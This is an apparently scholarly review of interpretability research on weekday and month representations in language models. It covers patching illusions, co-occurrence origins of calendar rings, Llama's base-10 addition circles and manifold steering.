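Whenever researchers patch only part of an activation, the patch may work through a dormant route. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda illustrate this with a simple network. It reads a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals *x*. The first value never affects the output, and the second is always zero. If the network runs on 1 and we patch from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two values equally, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The patch appears to succeed, but it works by making the second value nonzero, which never happens in a normal run.

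Averaging the rest of the activation, as in the weekday experiment, would not reveal this. If the inputs average zero, the patched values are (2.5, 2.5, 0) and the output is still 5.

The three researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the correct answer is Mary. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired. In an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, patching along the trained direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names. Copying the entire layer did not reduce the difference (−8%). When they deleted the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patches of 100 dimensions behaved similarly.

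Patches in the residual stream held up much better. The trained direction removed 140.7% of the difference, and 127.5% after the equivalent deletion, compared with 123.6% for copying the full activation. The researchers attribute this to the residual stream being a bottleneck. All earlier results for a token have to pass through it, so no path bypasses the patch.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that information in a network is usually spread over many neurons, and that there is no reason to expect natural activations to avoid directions that later weights map to zero. They also claim that a direction everyone accepts fails the deletion test. In the toy network, that direction is the third hidden value, which carries the signal. After they delete the part of it that the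 output weights map to zero, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.

A calculation that appears in neither paper weakens this last argument. The 1.8 comes from leaving the trimmed direction at its reduced length. The original test patches along the whole line that the trimmed direction defines, which gives 5, so the accepted direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the toy network has a single output and trimming leaves every direction that affects it on the same line. The toy example therefore can't show whether the deletion test works, though it does show how a patch can mislead.

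Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on measurement. The direction that removed 46.7% of the logit difference changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that closes half the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on factual recall, which trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. That objection doesn't apply to the Mary and John experiment, which used new names and templates for testing.

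*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines how the way a patch is chosen can lead to part of an activation changing the output more than the whole, as in the earlier result of 140.7% for the part and 123.6% for the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the remainder has the opposite effect. Training that rewards a larger effect selects such parts. When they changed only the training objective of DAS, so that it aimed to match the effect of the full input change, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing any learned patch with a patch of the whole activation.

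By these standards the weekday patch does fairly well. It acts on the residual stream, and Engels and colleagues also patched the whole activation for comparison. Patching the circle alone had an effect close to that of the full patch, and they reported no larger effect. They fitted their probe to the day labels rather than the model's output, so the fit didn't favor directions with a large effect on the output. Because the probe works within the top five principal components, it can't use a direction that stays constant across the prompts, like the second value in the toy network. That makes the simplest kind of dormant route unlikely, though a direction could still vary with the duration and normally play no role in identifying the day.

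The averaging remains a weakness, because probably no sentence produces an average activation with an ideal circle point added. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves for some simple settings that exchanging coordinates between natural activations must eventually produce unnatural ones, and finds such states with three common techniques. The patch shows that the circle is enough to set the answer when the rest of the activation is set to its average. To test whether the model needs the circle, researchers would have to remove the plane from an ordinary activation and leave everything else unchanged. The comparison with an average activation removes the whole layer, so it doesn't isolate the plane.

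## Calendar circles produced by word co-occurrence alone

Engels and colleagues showed that changing a model's ring of weekdays or months can change its answer, but their patching experiments give no evidence about why the ring formed. One possible explanation is word co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues found the same ring of months in a table of word vectors computed only from how often words appear near each other in Wikipedia. The table has no layers and can't answer questions, so its ring can't come from learning calendar arithmetic.

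### From counts to vectors

The researchers took 3.37 million articles, kept the 25,000 most common words, and counted pairs of words up to 16 places apart, with more weight on closer pairs. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the share of all such pairs that consist of words *i* and *j*, and let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be the shares of the two words on their own. The counts then go into a large matrix with the entries

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

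An entry is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they appear together three times as often as that. Word2vec, a standard method for learning word vectors, produces vectors whose dot products approximate these entries, so the researchers skipped the training and computed the vectors directly from the matrix.

The entry for two different months depended almost entirely on the gap between them, so January and February had about the same value as June and July.

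### Why equal gaps give a circle

The months are numbered 0 to 11, and *c*(*g*) is the table entry for two months whose numbers differ by *g*. December and January are neighbours, so *c*(11) = *c*(1), and in general *c*(12 − *g*) = *c*(*g*). Each row of the 12 × 12 table is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, which makes the table a circulant matrix.

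The principal components of the months come from the eigenvectors of this table, which are patterns of twelve numbers that the table rescales without changing their shape. Take a wave with *n* cycles a year, cos(2π*nj*/12) for month *j*. Multiplying it by the row for month *i* gives

Σ *c*(*g*) cos(2π*n*(*i*+*g*)/12) = cos(2π*ni*/12) · Σ *c*(*g*) cos(2π*ng*/12) − sin(2π*ni*/12) · Σ *c*(*g*) sin(2π*ng*/12)

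where each sum runs over the twelve gaps. The last sum is zero, because *c* has the same value at *g* and 12 − *g* while the sine has opposite signs. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a constant, λₙ = Σ *c*(*g*) cos(2π*ng*/12). The sine wave of the same frequency gives the same constant, so PCA finds the two as a pair with equal variance. Plotting one against the other for *n* = 1 puts the twelve months at equal distances round a circle, in order. The wave with *n* = 0 is the same for every month, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average.

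This symmetry doesn't by itself put the months in calendar order. The waves with *n* = 5 also form a ring of twelve, but it runs January, June, November, April and so on. The calendar ring dominates because *c*(*g*) falls smoothly as the gap widens, which makes λ₁ the largest of the constants. Karkada and colleagues model the fall as exponential, with a length *s* measured in half-years. If the year is treated as continuous, the squared amplitude of the *n*th pair of waves is

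2*s* / (1 + *s*²π²*n*²)

At *s* = 1, this gives 0.184 for the first pair, 0.049 for the second and 0.022 for the third, with a total of 0.313 over all *n*. The first circle holds about 59% of the variance left after centring, and the second about 16%. These shares are calculated from the formula, not measured in the paper. The paper's exact formula for twelve months gives 61% and 17%. If co-occurrence fell off faster, with *s* = 0.25 (about six weeks), the continuous formula would give the first circle only 41%.

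The second pair of waves completes two cycles a year. In a three-dimensional plot it bends the ring into a saddle, and the researchers found the same shape in the data. The exponential curve fits the counts well except where a month is paired with itself. That mismatch adds the same amount to every λₙ, which changes the components' shares but not their order. The 59% is therefore only approximate.

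The same ring appears in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, when it is given "The month of the year is" followed by a month. In the word table, "May" sits away from the circle because it is also a verb, and the researchers had to leave it out when they computed the plane. Gemma shows the same distortion when given the month name alone, but when the sentence comes first, the distortion fades from layer to layer. The model therefore uses context to correct the ring, which a fixed table can't do, though the correction involves word meaning, not arithmetic.

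A statistical origin would also explain why GPT-2 has clear rings for days and months but does no better than guessing on calendar arithmetic. The evidence is more direct for months than for weekdays, because Karkada and colleagues analysed months, calendar dates, years and US states, but not weekdays. For weekdays, the argument relies on the theory and on the plausible assumption that their co-occurrence also depends on the gap between days.

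### Sequences with ends

Years and number lines don't wrap round. The table for the years 1700 to 2020 still has nearly equal entries for equal gaps, but its rows don't wrap because 2020 isn't a neighbour of 1700. If the entries fall exponentially as the gap grows, the components are still sine and cosine waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. The first is a little over half a wave and mostly rises along the sequence. The second is about one full wave, so the middle of the sequence lies on one side and both ends on the other. Plotting the two against each other gives an arch. Later components add ripples like those other researchers had already reported in a model's count of characters.

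Karkada and colleagues found these curves in the word vectors for years and in Gemma. The curve from the word vectors has kinks at the two world wars, because the many articles about those years break the rule that co-occurrence depends only on the gap between two years. A linear probe could also read the year from a few of the waves, and the theory predicts that its error will shrink roughly in proportion to the number of components used. The researchers fitted such probes on 60 years and tested them on 60 others. Testing on held-out values therefore does not rule out co-occurrence as the explanation, because the word table also supports predictions for unseen years.

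Statisticians knew of the arch long before anyone looked for it in language models. Archaeologists saw it when they ordered finds by age, and psychologists named it the Guttman effect. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. They used multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA, and got two horseshoes, one for each party. To explain the shape, they modeled legislators as evenly spaced along a line from left to right, with similarity falling exponentially with distance. They proved that the first two components are then close to a sine and a cosine, which form a horseshoe when plotted against each other.

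Their formula matches the one for years at *s* = 2, and a calculation like the one above puts about 52% and 18% of the variance in the first two components. But each legislator in the model has only one number, a position between left and right, so the bend in the plot doesn't correspond to a second political dimension.

PCA can produce smooth curves even when the data has no underlying line and its only regularity is that each point lies near the one before. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) applies PCA to a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Each component is very nearly a cosine wave, and plotting any two against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure formed by two such waves.

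Neuroscientists have had the same problem with recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's demonstration of "phantom oscillations", which PCA finds in signals that merely vary smoothly or are shifted in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains how small shifts can produce them. If many neurons produce the same bump of activity with slightly different delays, their responses differ mainly by the bump's rate of change. PCA turns this difference into an additional component, although the neurons carry only one signal.

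According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), each component of a phantom oscillation has its own frequency, and lower frequencies account for more variance. The addition network of Nanda and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern, since it relied on five scattered frequencies, none of them below 14. The month ring does fit, with the yearly wave accounting for the most variance and the half-yearly wave the second most, as co-occurrence would predict. The frequencies can therefore be evidence against a smoothness artefact in the addition network but not in a ring of months.

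Smoothness along a line doesn't explain why the months form a closed ring. December also has to be close to January, as it is in Wikipedia's co-occurrence statistics. The difference between a line and a ring matters for the shuffled-order control, because seven days along an open arch are also in calendar order. Anyone claiming a ring should check that the gap between Sunday and Monday is about as wide as the other six gaps between consecutive days.

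### Blanking out the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle came only from sentences that mention two months by replacing *P*ᵢⱼ with *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ for every pair of months, as if the months were unrelated. This set 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries to zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for the 25,000 words. With "May" again left out of the PCA, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original values of the zeroed entries.

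The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment edited the matrix, not the text. Deleting the sentences would have been a harsher test because it would also have removed some co-occurrences between months and other words.

Those other words are what restores the circle. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The researchers describe this with a hidden variable, the time of year *t*. Each seasonal word *i* has a favourite date *t*ᵢ and becomes more or less likely as the year moves towards or away from it:

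*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*) · (1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here *g* is a symmetric bump that averages to zero over the year. Averaged over all dates, the probability that two words co-occur depends on their separate frequencies and on the gap *t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ. The whole seasonal vocabulary therefore has the same symmetry that produced the circle for months. The eigenvalues of its yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the blanked block always has 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, blanking the block hardly changes the leading waves.

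Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. The researchers built a small matrix from those ten words and the twelve months, blanked out the month pairs, and recovered the months in order. When they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead, they did not recover the order. This is a useful null baseline, but the comparison favours the seasonal words more than it should, because the researchers chose them by how strongly their links to the months followed a yearly wave. The selection therefore already used the calendar order. The test on the full vocabulary involved no such choice. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error as the researchers added more of them, though more slowly.

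The statistical explanation is therefore hard to rule out by filtering the training text. A language model trained on text with no lists of months, and no sentences that name two of them, could still learn the circle from how often each month appears near words about seasonal things such as skiing, hurricanes and school terms.

### How much room the model has

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each chunk of Wikipedia text, then trained an autoencoder to compress each chunk's list into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct it. PCA on the columns for the twelve months in the raw data already shows a circle, and the weights the autoencoder learned for the months show it too.

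The circle helps the network represent more words than it has dimensions. The words' directions then have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Earlier work had mostly treated this overlap as noise, although *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had noted that correlated features sometimes merge in a way that resembles PCA. Prieto and colleagues show that overlap can be useful when words tend to occur together. "Christmas" points in roughly the same direction as "December", so the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so the network doesn't reconstruct "Christmas" when it is absent.

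When the researchers gave the autoencoder more dimensions, the vectors for the months became closer to perpendicular and the ring disappeared. The first ten Roman numerals still lay in order at that larger size. Whether correlated text produces a ring therefore depends on how tightly the network has to compress, and on how common and how correlated the words are.

### Origin and use

Prieto and colleagues contrast the month circle with shapes that a task produces. They trained one network on modular addition and another to give the compass direction between pairs of large US cities. In these tasks, no pair of numbers or cities occurs together more often than any other, yet the first network formed circles and the second a map. Keeping only the directions that carry these shapes gave 94% accuracy on the addition task and 93% on the compass task, while deleting them gave 3% and 22%. The researchers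 suggest checking whether a shape matches correlations in the input. If it does, compression may explain it, and if the input has no such correlations, the shape must come from the task.

The rule works for both of their examples, but it can't settle the case of months in a language model, where the input is correlated and the task may also reward a circle. It also sorts shapes by origin, which doesn't determine whether a model uses them. A model could get the ring from word statistics early in training and later learn to use it for addition, because a ring in calendar order is convenient for calendar arithmetic however it arose. Karkada and colleagues say that language models exploit these shapes, and they cite Engels and colleagues as an example. The patches in Mistral and Llama changed the models' answers, and that result holds regardless of the ring's origin.

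The word table does undermine the inference from a ring that the model learned it in order to calculate. Given the text statistics, we would expect a month ring whether or not a model calculates with it, so finding one is little evidence either way.

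## Whether Llama adds on the calendar circle

A model could still calculate with a month ring that came from word statistics. On such a ring, adding six months to August means moving half a turn, to February. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" this way and concluded that it doesn't. In their account, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. The patches by Engels and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two methods.

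Feucht and colleagues gave Llama questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and plain sums such as "6+8=". Llama answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of those that passed December. This was a first hint that Llama doesn't add by turning a circle, because a circle has no first month and passing December should be as easy as passing any other month. Larger offsets, which are more common in questions that pass December, don't fully explain the gap. With offsets of twelve months or less, the published percentages work out to 66 out of 66 correct within the year and 52 out of 78 beyond it.

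The hint is weak, though. Engels and colleagues found that the slightly older Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, including many that required counting past December. They worded their prompts differently and compared only the model's scores for the twelve months, so the trouble with December may depend on how researchers ask the question.

### Finding a variable by swapping it

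To locate the calculation, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), the method behind the Mary and John experiment. Here they trained it to find the part of an activation that holds a particular quantity. Suppose the quantity is the starting month. The procedure takes two prompts:

1. Run the model on "six months after October" and save the activation at the last token.
2. Run it on "two months after April", and replace part of the activation there with the same part of the saved one.
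3. If that part holds the starting month and nothing else, the model should now answer "December", two months after October.

Neither prompt has December as its normal answer (they give April and June), so copying an answer across can't produce it. The "part" is a subspace, described by a matrix *R* whose *k* columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. If *h* is the activation being changed and *h*′ the saved one, the patched activation is

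*h* + *RR*ᵀ(*h*′ − *h*)

Training adjusts *R* until the predicted answer becomes likely across thousands of prompt pairs, while the model stays fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. Here *k* was at most 16, out of 4,096 dimensions.

The researchers set aside 512 pairs for testing, but drew both these and the 3,584 training pairs from the same set of prompts, those that Llama answers correctly. Weekdays have only 70 such prompts, so each appears about 100 times in the training pairs. The test accuracy shows that a subspace works for new pairings of familiar prompts, but is weaker evidence that it works for new prompts. The experiments that move activations between tasks are a harder test.

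### Layer 18

The offset reaches the last token at about layer 15, followed by the starting month, day or hour. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the starting item or the offset gave the predicted answer in 93% to 99% of test pairs on all three calendar tasks. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and swapping the answer now worked with an accuracy of 85% for months, 98% for weekdays and 94% for hours. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. Plain addition showed the same change at the same layer, but its two inputs were harder to separate beforehand (62% and 64%).

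The researchers then looked for the calendar ring with the same kind of probe that Engels and colleagues used. They found it in many successive layers at the token that names the month or day. At the last token, where the model combines the inputs, they couldn't reliably find a ring of answers until layers 22 to 25.

On its own this is thin evidence that layer 18 has no such ring, because the probe covers only the five directions in which activations vary most. A later paper, *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* by Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), may have found what the probe missed, though the two papers aren't fully independent because Raphaël Sarfati is an author of both. Arora, Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts about a conference that runs from January to March, "the same time as between May" and a month the model has to supply. The model has to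 infer the offset from the first two months and apply it to the third. They subtracted everything that single months and pairs of months could explain, leaving the part of the activation that depends on all three together. At layers 17 to 18 this part became organised by the answer modulo 12. Removing it from those layers onward sharply lowered accuracy, and shifting it moved the answer by the intended number of months.

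This doesn't necessarily conflict with Feucht and colleagues. Arora and colleagues measure organisation by the share of Fourier power at frequencies that depend only on the answer modulo 12, and a sum that the model hasn't yet wrapped round, such as "14" for February, would also score well. A calculation that isn't in the paper shows that if the activation held only the unwrapped sum on a circle of period 10, about 81% of the power would be at those frequencies. The figure is 42% for period 5, and 100% for period 2 because subtracting 12 never changes whether a number is odd or even. Random data would give 0.8%. The measure therefore can't distinguish "14" from "February", and doing so would take another experiment.

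### Fourteen or February

If Llama added months by rotating around the calendar circle, its state after the rotation would encode only an angle. Sums of 9 and 21 would then look identical, because both mean September. If Llama instead adds ordinary numbers, the two sums should still differ at layer 18.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching activations from month questions into plain sums, within the combined subspace that DAS had found for the two tasks. Patching from "six months after August" into a sum such as "3+5=" should make the model answer 14 (8+6). The model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers.

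Counting 114 as a success seems lenient but reasonable, because the proposed mechanism predicts this error. The researchers argue that the model represents the sum on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

The same patch also worked on questions Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of these interventions, the model produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. Llama had often added correctly but then failed to convert the sum to a month, which would explain the trouble with December better than a faulty rotation would.

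The researchers also did the reverse, moving the state from "6+8=" into a month question and expecting the answer "February". This succeeded at least 40% of the time on all three calendar tasks, and for months it came close to the model's normal accuracy. Chance is about 14% for weekdays and lower for the other two tasks.

These swaps are the strongest evidence that Llama doesn't add months by rotating around the calendar circle. When the model works on a month question, it produces a number that it can also use in ordinary addition. That number still distinguishes sums that differ by twelve, which would fall on the same point of a twelve-month circle.

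The weekday patches fitted only if Monday counted as 5 rather than 1, a shift the researchers found by looking at the results. For a later steering experiment, they got the most consistent results with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They admit that this is messy and that they have no good explanation. The two numberings are compatible because the steering used only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10 and the following Monday is 12, and on those circles 10 and 12 have the same positions as 0 and 2. This doesn't explain why the week should start at 5.

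### Steering with circles learned from sums

Earlier work suggested that language models represent numbers on similar circles. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models add by manipulating a helix.

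Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on prompts such as "8+5=" to read the sine and cosine of the sum from layer 18. They then used these probes to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and turning every circle to the position for 6 should make the model output "June". Averaged over many prompts, the target month received high probability.

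The researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius to get this effect, which they take as a sign that the features alone may not fully override later computation. Results for single prompts were also uneven, and steering largely failed on "three months after January". Several of the researchers work at Goodfire, which published a popular account of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. They call their story "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote there because of the enlargement.

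The researchers do not report a control that steers along random directions. This matters less than usual, because each push aims at a particular answer, such as June, and there is no reason to expect a random push of the same size to produce it. However, because the steering uses ten times the natural radius, the experiment shows what later layers can read but not how much they rely on these circles in an ordinary run.

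*Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026), an independent re-run that has not been peer reviewed, reproduced the probes and the steering. The steered model gave the target answer 55% of the time for weekdays and 65% for months. Lowering the steering factor from 10 to 5 raised the rate for months from 66% to 79%. Yudin also removed the twelve probe directions, trained new probes on what was left, and found similar circles for another two rounds. If the model holds the sum in several places, steering one of them leaves the others at the old value, which could explain why the steering has to be so strong.

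Yudin's removal experiments can't yet show whether the model needs the circles, because their results differ in ways no one has explained. Deleting the twelve directions at layer 18 lowered weekday accuracy only from 69% to 67% in one test, but to about 25% in another that seems to do the same thing with newly trained probes. Deleting such directions at eight layers together left accuracy at 29%, higher than in the second single-layer test.

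### Twenty-eight neurons

The neurons of layer 18 provide better evidence that the model needs this mechanism. For each neuron, Feucht and colleagues measured what fraction of the vector it adds to the residual stream lies in the subspace that holds the sum. A random vector would score about 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace. They set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons passed, about 0.2% of the layer. All the neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28, except one for hours.

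The researchers then zeroed the 28 neurons, or kept them and zeroed all the others in that MLP. The calendar figures below are for offsets within one cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept in that layer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

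The paper reports no test of removing 28 random neurons, but the third column of figures largely makes up for this. Removing the thousands of other neurons together lowers accuracy by 2 to 12 points, so removing any 28 of them would be unlikely to lower it by 40 or more. However, accuracy without the 28 selected neurons stays well above chance on every task, so other parts of the model can supply some of the answer.

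Feucht and colleagues ran several more baselines, most of them described in the appendices:

- The researchers compared the overlap between the subspaces for different tasks with that of 1,000 random pairs of subspaces, and found it far higher.
- They compared how closely the 28 neurons line up with the circles to the average for all neurons in the layer.
- They reversed the sign of the 28 neurons' activity, which brought accuracy on addition down to 3%.
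- They repeated the removals with other wordings. With one of them, weekday accuracy fell from 95% to 50%.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) repeats the removal on addition and reports that accuracy fell from 94.3% to 23.6%. It also finds the same periods with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP using a large dictionary of mostly inactive features. Removing 87 of these features lowered accuracy to 30.6%.

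The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. To find six months after August, the group with period 10 has to combine 6, at 216°, with 8, at 288°. The total is 504°, or 144° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 4. The group with period 5 also arrives at 4, and the group with period 20 at 14. Each neuron multiplies two quantities read from the residual stream. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 take one quantity mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the offset. The Clock algorithm needs such products, but Feucht and colleagues didn't compare how well the Clock and Pizza formulas fit, so it is still unknown how each group adds.

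Llama therefore probably does add on circles, but on circles that suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. In one of the more specific tests, removing just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right month to its neighbours, as it should if those neurons track odd and even. This result doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of circle, because a twelve-month ring could also track odd and even. The circles with periods 5 and 10 are the ones that don't fit a twelve-month year.

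### Carrying a month and adding to it

These findings are compatible with the patching results of Engels and colleagues, who changed the ring at the token that names the day or month. Their patches lost their effect after layers 15 to 17. Feucht and colleagues likewise found that changes at that token stop having an effect at about this depth. The addition happens at the last token, one or two layers later.

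A ring at the month's own token can represent the input without being used in the addition. It only has to give August a different position from the other months, in a form that later layers can read, and points for the seven days or twelve months would do this equally well in a scrambled order. To add with the ring, the model would have to rotate it by an amount that depends on the offset, but the evidence at layer 18 suggests that the model uses numbers instead. Patching experiments in Llama and Mistral support the claim that the output depends on the ring, but not the claim that the model adds by moving along it.

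Arora and colleagues give another example of structure that a model holds but doesn't use for the task. In their conference prompts, the activation was also neatly organised by the gap between the second and third months, and by the gap between the third and first. The answer requires neither gap, and removing the structure for either one had little effect. Their control experiments suggest that such patterns can arise simply because the months occur together in the prompt.

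### How far the result extends

Feucht and colleagues tested the base-10 account on one model, using three calendar concepts and questions that count forward. They didn't test questions that count backward, such as "four months before July", or questions that ask how far apart two months are. They also suspect that their threshold missed neurons with long periods, because with only the 28 neurons kept, most errors occurred when both numbers in a sum were large.

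Evidence from other models is partial. Yudin found strong probes in Qwen-2.5-7B only for periods 2 and 100. Arora and colleagues saw a shift from a two-month to a three-month representation in seven models, and could transplant the inferred offset from questions about hours into questions about months. That supports a mechanism shared across concepts, but it doesn't show that the mechanism works in base 10. Neither study repeated the patches between plain addition and calendar questions, which are the main evidence against rotation.

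*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, nevertheless describes the 28 neurons as "a truly general and reliable algorithm" and cites them as a reason to trust the model on unseen examples. Reliable addition wouldn't justify that trust, because Llama often computes the right sum but still outputs the wrong month.

Feucht and colleagues leave open how the model gets from 14 to February, and the calendar ring may help with this step. The ring appears at the last token in layers 22 to 25, after the sum has formed, and placing 14 on a ring with twelve positions would wrap it round to February. Researchers could test this by removing the ring from those layers and checking whether accuracy falls more on questions that count past December than on the rest.

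## Whether the space between the days means anything

All the patching results so far would hold even if the weekday ring were only seven points, so they give no evidence about whether the positions between the days represent anything, such as the time of day or uncertainty between two days.

### "Very late on Monday"

Engels and colleagues noted that the days in their earlier plots sat in clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring corners. To see whether the space between the days meant anything, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday" and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane of the unmodified day names. The "very early" version of each day lay towards the previous day, and the "very late" version towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave a similar pattern.

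They concluded from a plot alone that the circle respects a continuous notion of time. They did not move an activation along the circle to see whether the model then treated the hour as earlier or later. They also did not try phrases unrelated to time, which matters because almost any words placed before "Monday" will change its activation, and part of that change will usually fall in the plane of the circle.

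### A smooth curve through seven averages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did intervene. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and worked at the last token in layer 28, where the model is about to answer. Their points therefore stand for the answer, not for the day named in the question. The experiment had four steps:

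1. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components and average them for each answer, which gives seven points.
2. Draw a closed, smooth curve (a cubic spline) exactly through the seven points. The order of the points came from their angles in the top two components, not from the calendar.
3. Average the model's output probabilities for each answer, with one extra category for all other tokens, and draw a second curve through these seven averages. The researchers first took square roots of the probabilities, so that straight-line distance measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.
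4. Choose a start and an end day, place 50 points along the first curve between them, insert each point into 16 prompts, and record the output.

The comparison was with linear steering, which follows the straight line between the same two averages. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and some of it went to tokens that aren't days.

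To score a path, the researchers took the output *p* at each of its 50 points, found the nearest point *q* on the output curve, and added up the distances −log Σ√(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ). The total for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09. The line's totals are much larger than the curve's, but all of them are small for 50 points. For weekdays, the typical overlap Σ√(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) was about 99.3% for the curve and 98.2% for the line, where 100% means identical outputs.

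Linear steering also replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 components. This difference could have put linear steering at a disadvantage. It shouldn't matter for weekdays, because 49 prompts can vary in at most 48 dimensions, so the 64 components contain all the differences between them. It might matter for months, because 84 prompts can vary in up to 83 dimensions.

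A bigger problem for the continuity claim is that the curve passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should output those days in order whatever lies between them. The straight line from Monday to Thursday misses both averages, and on a perfect circle its midpoint would be only 22% of a radius from the centre. For neighbouring days the midpoint would be at 90% of the radius, so the two methods hardly differ there. The results therefore favour going round the ring over cutting across it, but they give little evidence about the arcs between neighbouring days.

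The two other main results have the same limitation. Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. But both curves are fitted, and any two loops that visit the days in the same order at similar spacing would correlate strongly. The researchers also searched for activations whose outputs would follow the output curve. The resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. Since the target outputs included Tuesday and Wednesday, the search had to find activations that produce those days, and that alone would bend the path outwards.

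The output curve interpolates between seven averages. An output that splits its probability evenly between Monday and Tuesday counts as natural if it lies near that curve, whether or not the model ever produces such a split on its own.

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a popular account of the work, describes seven clusters in a circle and says that a step along the curve shifts probability from one day to its neighbour. On that reading, the arc represents uncertainty between two answers rather than time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also steers by interpolating between averages for the days, and treats the result as evidence that the manifold influences the model's behaviour.

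### Steering earlier in the model

Gradual changes in output are easy to produce at layer 28, because only a few layers remain before the logits. Moving steadily from one answer's activation to another's tends to lower the first answer's logit and raise the second's, so the probabilities shift gradually. Moving between the activations of two unrelated answers, such as "Paris" and "blue", might have the same effect, but Wurgaft and colleagues did not test this.

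Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of curve but steered at the weekday's own token in layer 2, which left most of the network to process the result. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" because arithmetic questions push the model to name a day, which could force the output into seven categories. Day names got 74% of the next-token probability in the arithmetic questions and only 2% in these sentences.

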